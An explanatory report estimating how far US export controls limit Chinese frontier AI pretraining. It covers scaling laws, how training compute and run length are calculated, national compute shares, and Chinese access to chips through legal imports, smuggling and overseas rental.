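# Compute limits on Chinese frontier pretraining, and whether distillation can make up for them

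## How compute limits the training of a frontier model

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The most capable ones, called frontier models, owe much of their ability to the amount of arithmetic used to train them, which requires specialized chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the leading-edge chips, and the United States has broadly restricted their export to China since October 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. As a result, Chinese labs have much less compute (computing capacity, counted either as chips in place or as operations performed) than American ones. Yet Chinese models trail American ones by months rather than many years. One common explanation is distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs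 of a stronger one, the teacher. Here the term includes training on text the teacher has generated, even if the student's developers see nothing else from the teacher.

According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the American developers with the most compute in 2025 and 2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (GLM), MiniMax and ByteDance. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. Several of the examples below come from DeepSeek because it publishes its models along with long technical reports.

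### What a larger run buys

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its parameters are the billions or trillions of adjustable numbers that turn a sequence of tokens into a prediction of the next one. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model works through trillions of tokens of text and other data. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software then shifts each parameter slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model's average prediction error is called the loss. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

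Everything after that is post-training. Developers fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks, an automatic check or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a recent case. DeepSeek pretrained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens, made separate specialists for mathematics, coding and other fields through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and finally trained a single model with the specialists as its teachers. (That last step is distillation too, though all of it happened inside one company.)

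Post-training can add a great deal to a model's capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss therefore measures only the base model, but researchers can still use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, as Anthropic's chief science officer notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

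Loss falls with unusual regularity as compute rises. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) reports that, across many small models, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, provided that the model and its data grew together. At that rate, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and a hundred times lowers it by about 21 percent. Each further tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by a slightly smaller amount.

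Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a more detailed formula to more than 400 models:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is inherently unpredictable. The middle term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the last term is the loss added by training on too few tokens, so increasing only N or only D soon brings little improvement. The team concluded that N and D should grow in equal proportion, and tested this by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which used the same compute budget but had four times as many parameters and far less training data.

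Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. Developers now often go well past it because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. DeepSeek's larger V4 model was trained on about 670 tokens for each parameter active on a given token.

All these curves describe one training method at different sizes, and better methods shift the whole curve down. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) plausibly suggests that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute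 in a few months. If that is right, methods and compute both contributed, and the public data do not separate their effects. Better methods can help a lab that is short of chips, but a lab with plenty can use them too, at a larger scale.

### What a run costs in operations

The size of a pretraining run follows from two quantities. Let N be the number of parameters that work on each token, and D the number of tokens in training, counting a repeated token each time the model sees it. The total compute C, in floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications), is then roughly

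C = 6 × N × D

The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training takes per parameter per token, a count that goes back to Kaplan and colleagues. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations. The software then works backward through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the prediction's error, so that the model can learn from it. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

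A dense model uses every parameter for every token, so N is the model's size. DeepSeek-V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 are mixture-of-experts models. Part of each layer consists of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a study of how to run Kimi K3 quickly, reports that the model's router picks 16 of 896 experts and that two shared experts also process every token. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, its active parameters, for any one token. Since N is the active count, each training token takes about a thirtieth of the compute it would take in a dense model of the same total size.

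The mixture-of-experts design saves arithmetic but not memory. All the experts have to be loaded, because the next token may be routed to any of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral, an older and smaller mixture that does as much arithmetic per token as a 13-billion-parameter model but takes up as much memory as one with 47 billion. The largest mixtures have to be spread over many chips, which pass tokens back and forth, so they depend heavily on memory and on the links between chips.

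The rule also leaves things out. Attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, adds arithmetic that grows with the length of text in view. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their models mostly looked at 1,024 tokens at a time. By their formula, in a standard dense model whose internal vectors hold 7,168 numbers, attention would cost as much as everything else once the text reached about 86,000 tokens. (V4 accepts a million, with an attention design that compresses or skips most of them.)

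A bigger omission when comparing labs is that 6ND covers only one pretraining run. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which one commentator, in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, judged had used almost as much compute as pretraining in Grok 4, an American model from 2025. It also leaves out the experiments, failed attempts and synthetic data that precede the final training run, which produces the released model. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes that, by convention, training compute means only the compute for that final version. A lab's R&D compute is the wider total, which includes experiments and synthetic data.

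### How long a run takes

A second formula turns operations into time:

days = C / (chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × share of time running × 86,400)

The last number is the seconds in a day. Halving the precision with which a chip stores numbers roughly doubles its peak speed, so the peak speed used has to be the one for the run's number format.

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak computing capacity that goes to useful model calculation. It stays well below 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a ByteDance run that reached 55.2 percent on 12,288 chips.

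The share of time running accounts for the hours when training is stopped. *MoFa* (2025), which models the performance of pretraining systems, includes in those hours the time spent starting the job, saving copies of the model and recovering from faults. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, yet kept the share above 90 percent. A later system, ByteRobust, reached 97 percent over three months on 9,600 chips.

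Within these ranges, good engineering can roughly double a cluster's output, by raising utilization from 30 to 55 percent and running time from 90 to 97 percent, but it cannot make up for a tenfold shortage of chips.

An invented example shows how the two formulas fit together. Suppose a lab plans a model with 200 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens. Then

C = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

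which is about a tenth of the largest run that Epoch AI lists. The lab has 20,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, close to an H100's speed with 16-bit numbers, and it gets 40 percent utilization and 90 percent running time. Its cluster performs 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so the run takes 77 days. A lab with 2,000 such chips would need 772 days.

Nobody is likely to wait that long. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as the practical maximum, and gw mentions outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs. Epoch AI estimates that the compute in frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the frontier would have advanced by the time a model finished a year of training.

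The lab with 2,000 chips will therefore shrink the run. To finish in 77 days, it has to cut C tenfold, for instance by training a model with 63 billion active parameters on 12.6 trillion tokens. Under the 2020 exponent, its loss would be about 12 percent higher, though this is only a rough guide because the exponent comes from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. Chip shortages matter for China mainly because they force labs to train smaller models or use fewer tokens, since they seldom make a run impossible.

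### The H100-equivalent

Fleets of different chips are usually compared in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI calculates this figure by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100e. About 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equal one H100e, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025).

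The unit ignores memory, networking and software. Nvidia's H100 and H200 count the same because they have the same processing performance, but the H200 has more and faster high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory that sits beside the processor) and is better at running finished models, as the think tank IFP explains in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. The distortion can be large. In Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an index that also includes memory and the links between chips shows the world's capacity for running AI agents growing 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in plain 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

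Epoch AI argues that the conversion is more accurate for training, because arithmetic is usually the bottleneck there. It can still be off for Chinese chips. You et al., for example, found no published 8-bit speed for Huawei's Ascend 910C and assumed that it was about double the 16-bit speed. The H100e count also doesn't reflect weak chip-to-chip links or unreliable software, which lower the utilization and running time in the duration formula. Two fleets with equal H100e can therefore need quite different numbers of days for the same run.

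### Country, company and training run

Estimates of the American lead in compute can refer to the chips in each country, the compute that one company can use, or the FLOP in one final training run. People often confuse these measures, which can give very different multiples.

A country's chips have many owners and many uses besides frontier AI. The compute a company can use also differs from what it owns. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, and that Google DeepMind cannot use much of Google's because it goes to outside customers or other parts of the business. A Chinese company that rents chips abroad adds to its own compute but not to the stock of chips in China. The compute available for the final training run depends on how a lab divides its total between that run, its experiments and its users.

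The following numbers are invented. Both final runs last 90 days and have the same chip speed, utilization and running time as the example above.

| Level | Country A | Country B | Compute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the country | 10 million H100e | 1 million H100e | 10 |
| Compute the leading lab can spend | 1 million H100e | 50,000 H100e | 20 |
| Chips in the lab's final run | 50,000 H100e | 25,000 H100e | 2 |
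| Compute in that run | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 7 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 |

The company gap in this example is ten times the training-run gap, though both figures are correct. Country B's compute is spread over more small users, so its leading lab has less than the national total suggests. That lab puts half of its compute into one training run, while its rival in Country A puts in a twentieth. During those three months, Country B's lab has 25,000 H100e left for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers, while Country A's has 950,000.

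## How much AI compute the United States and China have

Published estimates put China's share of the world's AI compute at just over 5 percent, about 10 percent or about 14 percent. They differ mostly because they count different chips. The lowest covers chips that Chinese companies own, the middle one covers chips in China, and the highest adds chips abroad that Chinese companies can use remotely.

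The middle figure comes from a database of chip imports that Epoch AI launched in October 2026. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, which joins processor and memory, so customs records can show where they go next. Epoch AI combines those records with estimates of China's own production. On this basis, its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a country-level gap of about sevenfold.

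The gap seems to be widening. The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the database, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The report also estimates that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number. If China has 18 percent of the chips and 10 percent of the compute, its average chip is a little over half as fast as the world average.

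The 5 percent figure is based on sales, not shipments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) starts from the number of chips each designer has sold and assigns them to buyers using company filings and analysts' estimates. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 percent, so the American share was at least 13 times the Chinese share. Google had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's compute.

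The gap is wider when compute is counted by owner, partly because American companies own data centers outside the United States. The Chinese figure also leaves out smuggled chips, rented overseas compute and chips from China's smaller designers, because it includes only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips sold to customers in mainland China.

A third method is to add up known data centers, but this works poorly for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) charted Epoch AI's records of individual clusters and labeled the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because the records cover few Chinese sites and little information about those sites is public.

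### ChinaTalk's count

The ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to estimate China's total compute. It adds up four sources of chips and reaches about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, or 14 percent of a world total of roughly 20 million.

| Source of chips | Central estimate (million H100e) | 90% range (million H100e) | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
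| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.40 to 0.57 | Nvidia chips, with a few from AMD |
| Smuggled | 0.45 | 0.19 to 1.35 | High-end Nvidia chips, mostly from 2024 and 2025 |
| Made in China | 0.90 | 0.56 to 1.10 | Huawei 0.70, nine other designers 0.20 |
| Overseas | 1.03 | 0.60 to 1.80 | Data centers that Chinese companies use remotely, mainly in Southeast Asia |
| Total | 2.8 | 1.8 to 4.8 | |

China's legal imports show why its share looks larger when counted in chips. About 1.5 million of the nearly 2 million imported chips are H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules. Together, these H20s equal only 0.22 million H100e.

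The four estimates vary in reliability. Sales by Nvidia and AMD appear in company filings, and several Chinese chip designers publish shipments or revenue. The smuggled and overseas figures come from simulations that draw on press reports, court cases and tender documents, and a single news story can change them substantially. ChinaTalk's central estimate of smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when American prosecutors described a plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

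The range for the total is probably too wide, though. Its ends, 1.8 and 4.8 million, are almost exactly what results from adding up the four low ends and the four high ends. That would be right only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction at once. If their errors are independent, the 90 percent range shrinks to something like 2.2 to 4 million. (This says nothing about sources of error that ChinaTalk left out, such as chips that have burned out.)

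In a companion article, Nick Corvino estimated China's compute from how much the country would need to train and serve its models. He also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, and ChinaTalk reports that the two authors compared notes only after finishing.

The match between the two estimates is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. An estimate from demand has to assume a utilization rate, and the same workload implies twice as many chips at 20 percent utilization as at 40 percent. It also misses idle chips, which a count of purchases includes. Both estimates have enough room for error that they could easily have differed by half a million chips or more, so their agreement to within a few percent is partly luck. ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

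### Reconciling 5, 10 and 14 percent

ChinaTalk's components make it possible to rebuild all three shares by widening the definition one step at a time.

| What counts as Chinese compute | Running total (million H100e) | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Nvidia and AMD imports, plus Huawei chips | 1.16 | 5.8% |
| Adding China's smaller chip designers | 1.37 | 6.8% |
| Adding smuggled chips | 1.82 | 9.1% |
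| Adding overseas compute | 2.85 | 14.2% |

The first row has the same scope as Epoch AI's ownership figure and is close to it. The third row approximates all the chips in China and is close to the 10 percent in the import data. Using Epoch AI's own median for smuggling, 660,000 H100e, would raise the third row to 2.03 million, or 10.1 percent. Customs records track smuggling less closely than this match suggests, because smuggled servers appear in some countries' records and not in others'. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

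Raising China's share from 10 to 14 percent doesn't change the world total, because the overseas chips are already included in the 20 million. A count by ownership assigns them to the company that owns the data center, while a count by imports assigns them to Malaysia or another host country. Any count that credits them to China should therefore subtract them from that owner or host country.

The dates also differ, since the 20 million figure is for the end of 2025 and the import data run into 2026. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a few months matter. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported an earlier Epoch AI total that was a quarter below the 20 million.

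The 10 percent figure is the best starting point for comparing the two countries' compute because it is measured the same way for both. Other estimates are similar. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that the United States had 75 percent of advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had 15 percent, and projected little change through 2027. The American share has held up, but 15 percent now looks high for China unless it includes chips abroad.

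### China's official figure

China's official figure for its "intelligent computing power" was 2,592 exaFLOP per second (an exaFLOP is 10^18 operations) at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year. Chi and Xu (2026) report it in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in the state-run Global Times, but do not give the issuing body, the machines covered or the precision of the arithmetic. The precision matters most, because the figure is equivalent to about 2.6 million H100e if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic but only 1.3 million if it refers to faster 8-bit arithmetic.

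An earlier official figure helps to choose between the 16-bit and 8-bit readings. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that gave 1,590 exaFLOP per second for the end of 2025, which would be 1.6 million H100e at 16 bits or 0.8 million at 8 bits. For about the same time, ChinaTalk counted 1.37 million H100e in China without smuggled chips and 1.82 million with them. The 16-bit reading falls between those two counts. The 8-bit reading is below even the combined low ends of ChinaTalk's ranges for legal imports and Chinese-made chips, about 0.96 million.

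Shipments give a rougher check. Between the two dates, the official total grew by about 1,000 exaFLOP per second. Chi and Xu report that 2.0 million AI accelerators shipped in the first half of 2026. If the third quarter continued at that pace, about 3 million chips supplied the increase, averaging roughly 330 trillion operations per second each. If these are 16-bit operations, the average new chip has a third of the performance of an H100, close to the average of 0.37 for Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count. If they are 8-bit operations, it has only a sixth, which is possible only if most of the new chips were very weak.

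So the figure most likely refers to 16-bit arithmetic on machines inside China, though it could also be an 8-bit figure that leaves out many private data centers. We can't tell from the numbers whether officials count smuggled chips.

The official figure of 2.6 million is better compared with the 1.82 million H100e that ChinaTalk found inside China than with ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million, more than a third of which is overseas. ChinaTalk's estimate is also at least half a year older, and growth since then could easily account for the difference between 1.82 million and 2.6 million.

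China is adding compute very quickly, but probably not quickly enough to increase its share of the world total. The official Chinese total grew by 146 percent, or about 2.5-fold, but the world's stock has grown faster than that on Emberson's figures. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) gives a slower rate, with the compute sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock of 20 million H100e grew at only that rate, it would have reached about 40 million by the end of September 2026, and the official Chinese total would be 6 or 7 percent of it.

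### From a national total to one training run

A Chinese lab can put only a small part of these totals into one pretraining run. Many of the chips are used for inference, which means running finished models for users. Some chips suit inference much better than training. The H20, which makes up almost half of the legally imported compute, has slow arithmetic but fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference.

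Chi and Xu estimate from DeepSeek's published operating data that one Huawei Ascend chip can earn about $17.60 an hour serving users at off-peak prices. At that rate, using 8,192 of these chips for a 90-day training run would mean giving up about $310 million in revenue, assuming customers would have bought all the chips' output.

The rest of the hardware has many owners. The largest group of identical chips in ChinaTalk's count of Chinese-made chips is 650,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, equivalent to 0.5 million H100e, and no single lab has them all. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the domestic supply of 2025 as split among various developers and prone to defects, which makes large training runs harder, though not impossible. American compute is also divided. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute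 as a Chinese counterpart, much less than the national ratio of 9 to 1, presumably because several large American labs and many cloud customers share the American total.

Pooling chips from different owners would help less than the totals suggest. In a pretraining run, the chips work on the same model and have to exchange results at every step, so a slow or faulty chip can hold up the others. China's stock includes several generations of Nvidia chips, some AMD chips, and chips from at least ten Chinese designers, with different memory sizes, number formats and software. Chi and Xu describe FlagOS, a Chinese software system that connects 35 chips from 21 makers and can adapt a new model to 12 of them within a day. That makes it easier to move a model between chips, but keeping mixed hardware synchronized for months is a harder problem.

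Even a uniform cluster needs more chips if each one is weaker. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, which would use more energy and make it harder to spread the work across the chips. Known clusters of Chinese chips are far smaller than that. China Telecom trained a model in 2026 on 8,192 910Cs, about 6,300 H100e, or 0.2 percent of ChinaTalk's total. The food-delivery company Meituan used 50,000 Chinese-made chips, which would be 1.4 percent of the total if each was as fast as a 910C.

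ChinaTalk also discounts the overseas chips, arguing that delays in communication with China probably rule out large-scale training on them. That objection holds for a training run split between China and Malaysia, but not for one inside a single foreign data center. The reader who cited the official figure made this point and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. But pretraining mostly uses public text, and the lab has to bring home only the finished model, which is one or two terabytes for a model as large as DeepSeek's V4. Because the overseas data centers also hold some of the newest Nvidia chips, they may be the part of China's compute best suited to frontier pretraining.

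## American chips that Chinese labs buy, smuggle or rent

About two-thirds of the compute in ChinaTalk's count comes from American-designed chips. Chinese companies bought some of these chips legally and got others from smugglers, but they use the largest group remotely, in data centers abroad. The three channels supply different chips, so the channels are not equally useful for pretraining.

### Legal sales

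In October 2022 the US government began requiring licenses to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and it normally refused to grant them. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, summarizes the rule as a ban on any chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. The rule was narrower than that, covering only chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the links but not the arithmetic, and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800.

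The H800's slower links between chips were a mild handicap for pretraining. They lower utilization, but an H800 can do as much arithmetic as an H100. DeepSeek trained V3, released in 2024, on H800s.

A second rule, announced in October 2023, changed the test so that fast arithmetic alone was enough to restrict a chip. It also required a license to sell restricted chips to companies headquartered in China, even when the chips were going to another country, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained at the time. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has fast links and memory but only 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed.

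| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Link speed (GB per second) | Memory speed (TB per second) | Legal sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 | 2.0 | Ended in 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 400 | 2.0 | Until late 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 3.4 | Never without a license |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | 3.4 | Until late 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 4.0 | From 2024, with a halt in 2025 |
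| H200 | 989 | 900 | 4.8 | Case by case since January 2026 |

The H20 suits inference because generating text depends heavily on memory. To produce one token for one user, a chip has to read every active parameter from memory, and it then performs only two operations with each. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, that is one operation per byte. An H100 can do almost 300 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so most of its arithmetic capacity sits idle. An H20 can do 37, which is still plenty, and its faster memory lets it generate the text slightly sooner. (Serving many users at once spreads each read over more tokens and brings back some of the H100's advantage.)

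In pretraining, a chip applies each parameter it reads from memory to thousands of tokens at once, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. The lab in the earlier example needed 77 days with 20,000 chips of roughly H100 speed. With 20,000 H20s it would need 520 days, and it would need about 135,000 H20s to finish in 77 days.

Prices also suggest that buyers wanted the H20 for something other than its raw computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or around $80,000 per H100-equivalent of computing power. Smuggled H100s in the same report resold for about $50,000 each, so computing power was cheaper on the black market than in legal H20s.

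In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a license for the H20 too, which stopped sales. The US lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited imports of the chip. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. President Trump's announcement in December that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China fits that explanation, but Beijing may also have wanted to guarantee customers for Huawei.

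The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, previously presumed that it would deny licenses to export it to China. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made case-by-case review official on January 15, 2026. Sellers now have to show, among other things, that American customers have enough supply and that a third party in the United States has tested the chips, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

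*BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a summary by another law firm, ArentFox Schiff, adds that the exported processing power may not exceed half of what goes to customers in the United States. The application must also list the buyer's Chinese cloud customers. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, by the data center contractor Introl, also mentions a 25 percent tariff.

McGuire calculated that if Nvidia exported three million H200s to China in 2026, about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia produces, China would gain more compute that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Those chips alone would provide more compute than the 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's entire count. Split equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, they would give each company 750,000. A data center with 750,000 H200s would be almost three times as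 powerful as xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest operating when McGuire wrote.

The three million chips were a scenario, and the licensing terms that followed make it look unlikely. As of May 2026, licenses reportedly allowed each customer at most 75,000 chips (King, 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*), so reaching three million would take at least 40 customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, remained off limits. A license also doesn't guarantee a sale, since China had already turned away H20s the US was willing to export.

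Even so, one lab with 75,000 H200s in a single data center could perform about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, assuming 40 percent utilization and 90 percent running time. That is roughly two-fifths of the compute used for the largest training run on Epoch AI's list. The cap therefore limits China's total compute much more than it limits what one well-supplied company can train.

### Smuggling

Smugglers can supply chips that Nvidia is barred from selling to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip is diverted from the legal supply chain and then sold in China, so Epoch AI made one estimate of the total from diversions and another from sales.

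The supply-side estimate starts with public allegations from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. These allegations cover 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents, and two cases account for almost 90 percent of that total.

In the larger case, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that was passing it on to China, although the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth arrived. The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly that the other 50,000 are in China.

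Epoch AI discounts the smuggling allegations because some may be false or exaggerated, then scales up the total because most smuggling probably goes undetected. Its central assumption is that 25 percent is detected, a rate it based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

A rough version of the calculation counts three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the rest, which gives about 190,000 H100e. Subtracting 20 percent for inaccurate reporting leaves 153,000, and dividing that by 0.25 gives about 610,000. Epoch AI's full simulation has a median of 530,000.

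The detection rate affects the estimate most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible, and that range alone changes the estimate eightfold.

The estimate from the buyers' end multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells. Selling restricted chips is legal within China, so journalists have been able to interview sellers and look at contracts. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips that buyers bring in without a vendor. The median estimate for the two years is 700,000 H100e.

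Epoch AI's method of combining the two estimates raises its headline figure slightly. It gives more weight to the estimate with a median of 530,000 than to the one with a median of 700,000, so a weighted average of the medians would be below 615,000. But it averages the simulated outcomes, and a few very high ones raise the result to 660,000. Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only to the extent that the estimates are independent. They overlap somewhat, because the sellers the Financial Times found in China may have been offering some of the same Supermicro servers.

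Other estimates are lower than Epoch AI's but compatible with it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, and ChinaTalk extended that work to estimate 452,000 H100e through 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is higher because it counts more chips and assumes that more of them were B200s, each worth more than two H100s. All three rely on much of the same reporting, so their agreement only modestly supports any of them.

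Trade records provide a more independent check. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce this gap if exporters hid the destination or contents from Malaysian officials, while importers, who were breaking no Chinese law, declared the servers on arrival. Epoch AI describes the pattern as consistent with smuggling, and the data don't support a much stronger claim, because countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. For example, if a server made in Malaysia travels through Hong Kong, China may record it as Malaysian while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Also, not every server contains AI chips.

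If the whole $3.2 billion difference was smuggled AI servers, it would amount to between 65,000 and 180,000 H100e, depending on whether the declared values were closer to black-market or manufacturers' prices. That is at most about a quarter of Epoch AI's median. The mismatch therefore supports the view that smuggling is large, but it is little help in determining whether the total is 300,000 or a million.

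Smuggled chips are probably more important for training than one would expect from their number. CNAS (2025) estimated that they made up about 10 percent (range 1 to 40) of the training compute China acquired in 2024, but 6 percent (range 1 to 30) of the inference compute. China could buy H20s legally for inference, but it had few legal sources of chips as good for training as an H100.

Smuggled chips are hard to assemble into a large cluster. Many of the orders in Epoch AI's sources are for 200 or 300 chips. One of the bigger orders, for a Chinese appliance company, was worth $120 million, or about 2,400 H100s. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about half a year, bundled into larger contracts. A lab would need about 80 orders of 250 chips to build a cluster of 20,000. The alleged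 Supermicro scheme was big enough to supply several such clusters, but the public evidence doesn't show who ended up with the servers.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid these difficulties by renting. American rules restricted who could receive a chip but generally not who could use it over the internet, so a Chinese lab could legally train on B200s in Malaysia that it could not bring to China. The data center's owner also handled power and repairs.

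The largest Chinese companies have openly used American chips abroad. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's planned capacity for five to seven years. In one arrangement, a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a site in Johor, in southern Malaysia, according to a New York Times report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

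In December 2025, Tencent, the owner of WeChat, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, Carnegie reports. Those chips equal about 34,000 H100e. If they are all in one place, they could complete the 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP run from the earlier example in about 45 days. The price is roughly $35,000 per H100e, less than a smuggled H100 cost, although Tencent won't own the chips when the deal ends.

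Estimates of the total are much less certain than these individual deals. King estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. For the upper figure, King started with the 20 million H100e sold through 2025 and subtracted chips that belong to companies without cloud businesses, chips sold to China and chips set aside for American frontier labs. The total would be that high only if Chinese companies rented everything left over, which is nearly all the compute available for rent in the world. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and King considers it closer to the truth. It falls within ChinaTalk's range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

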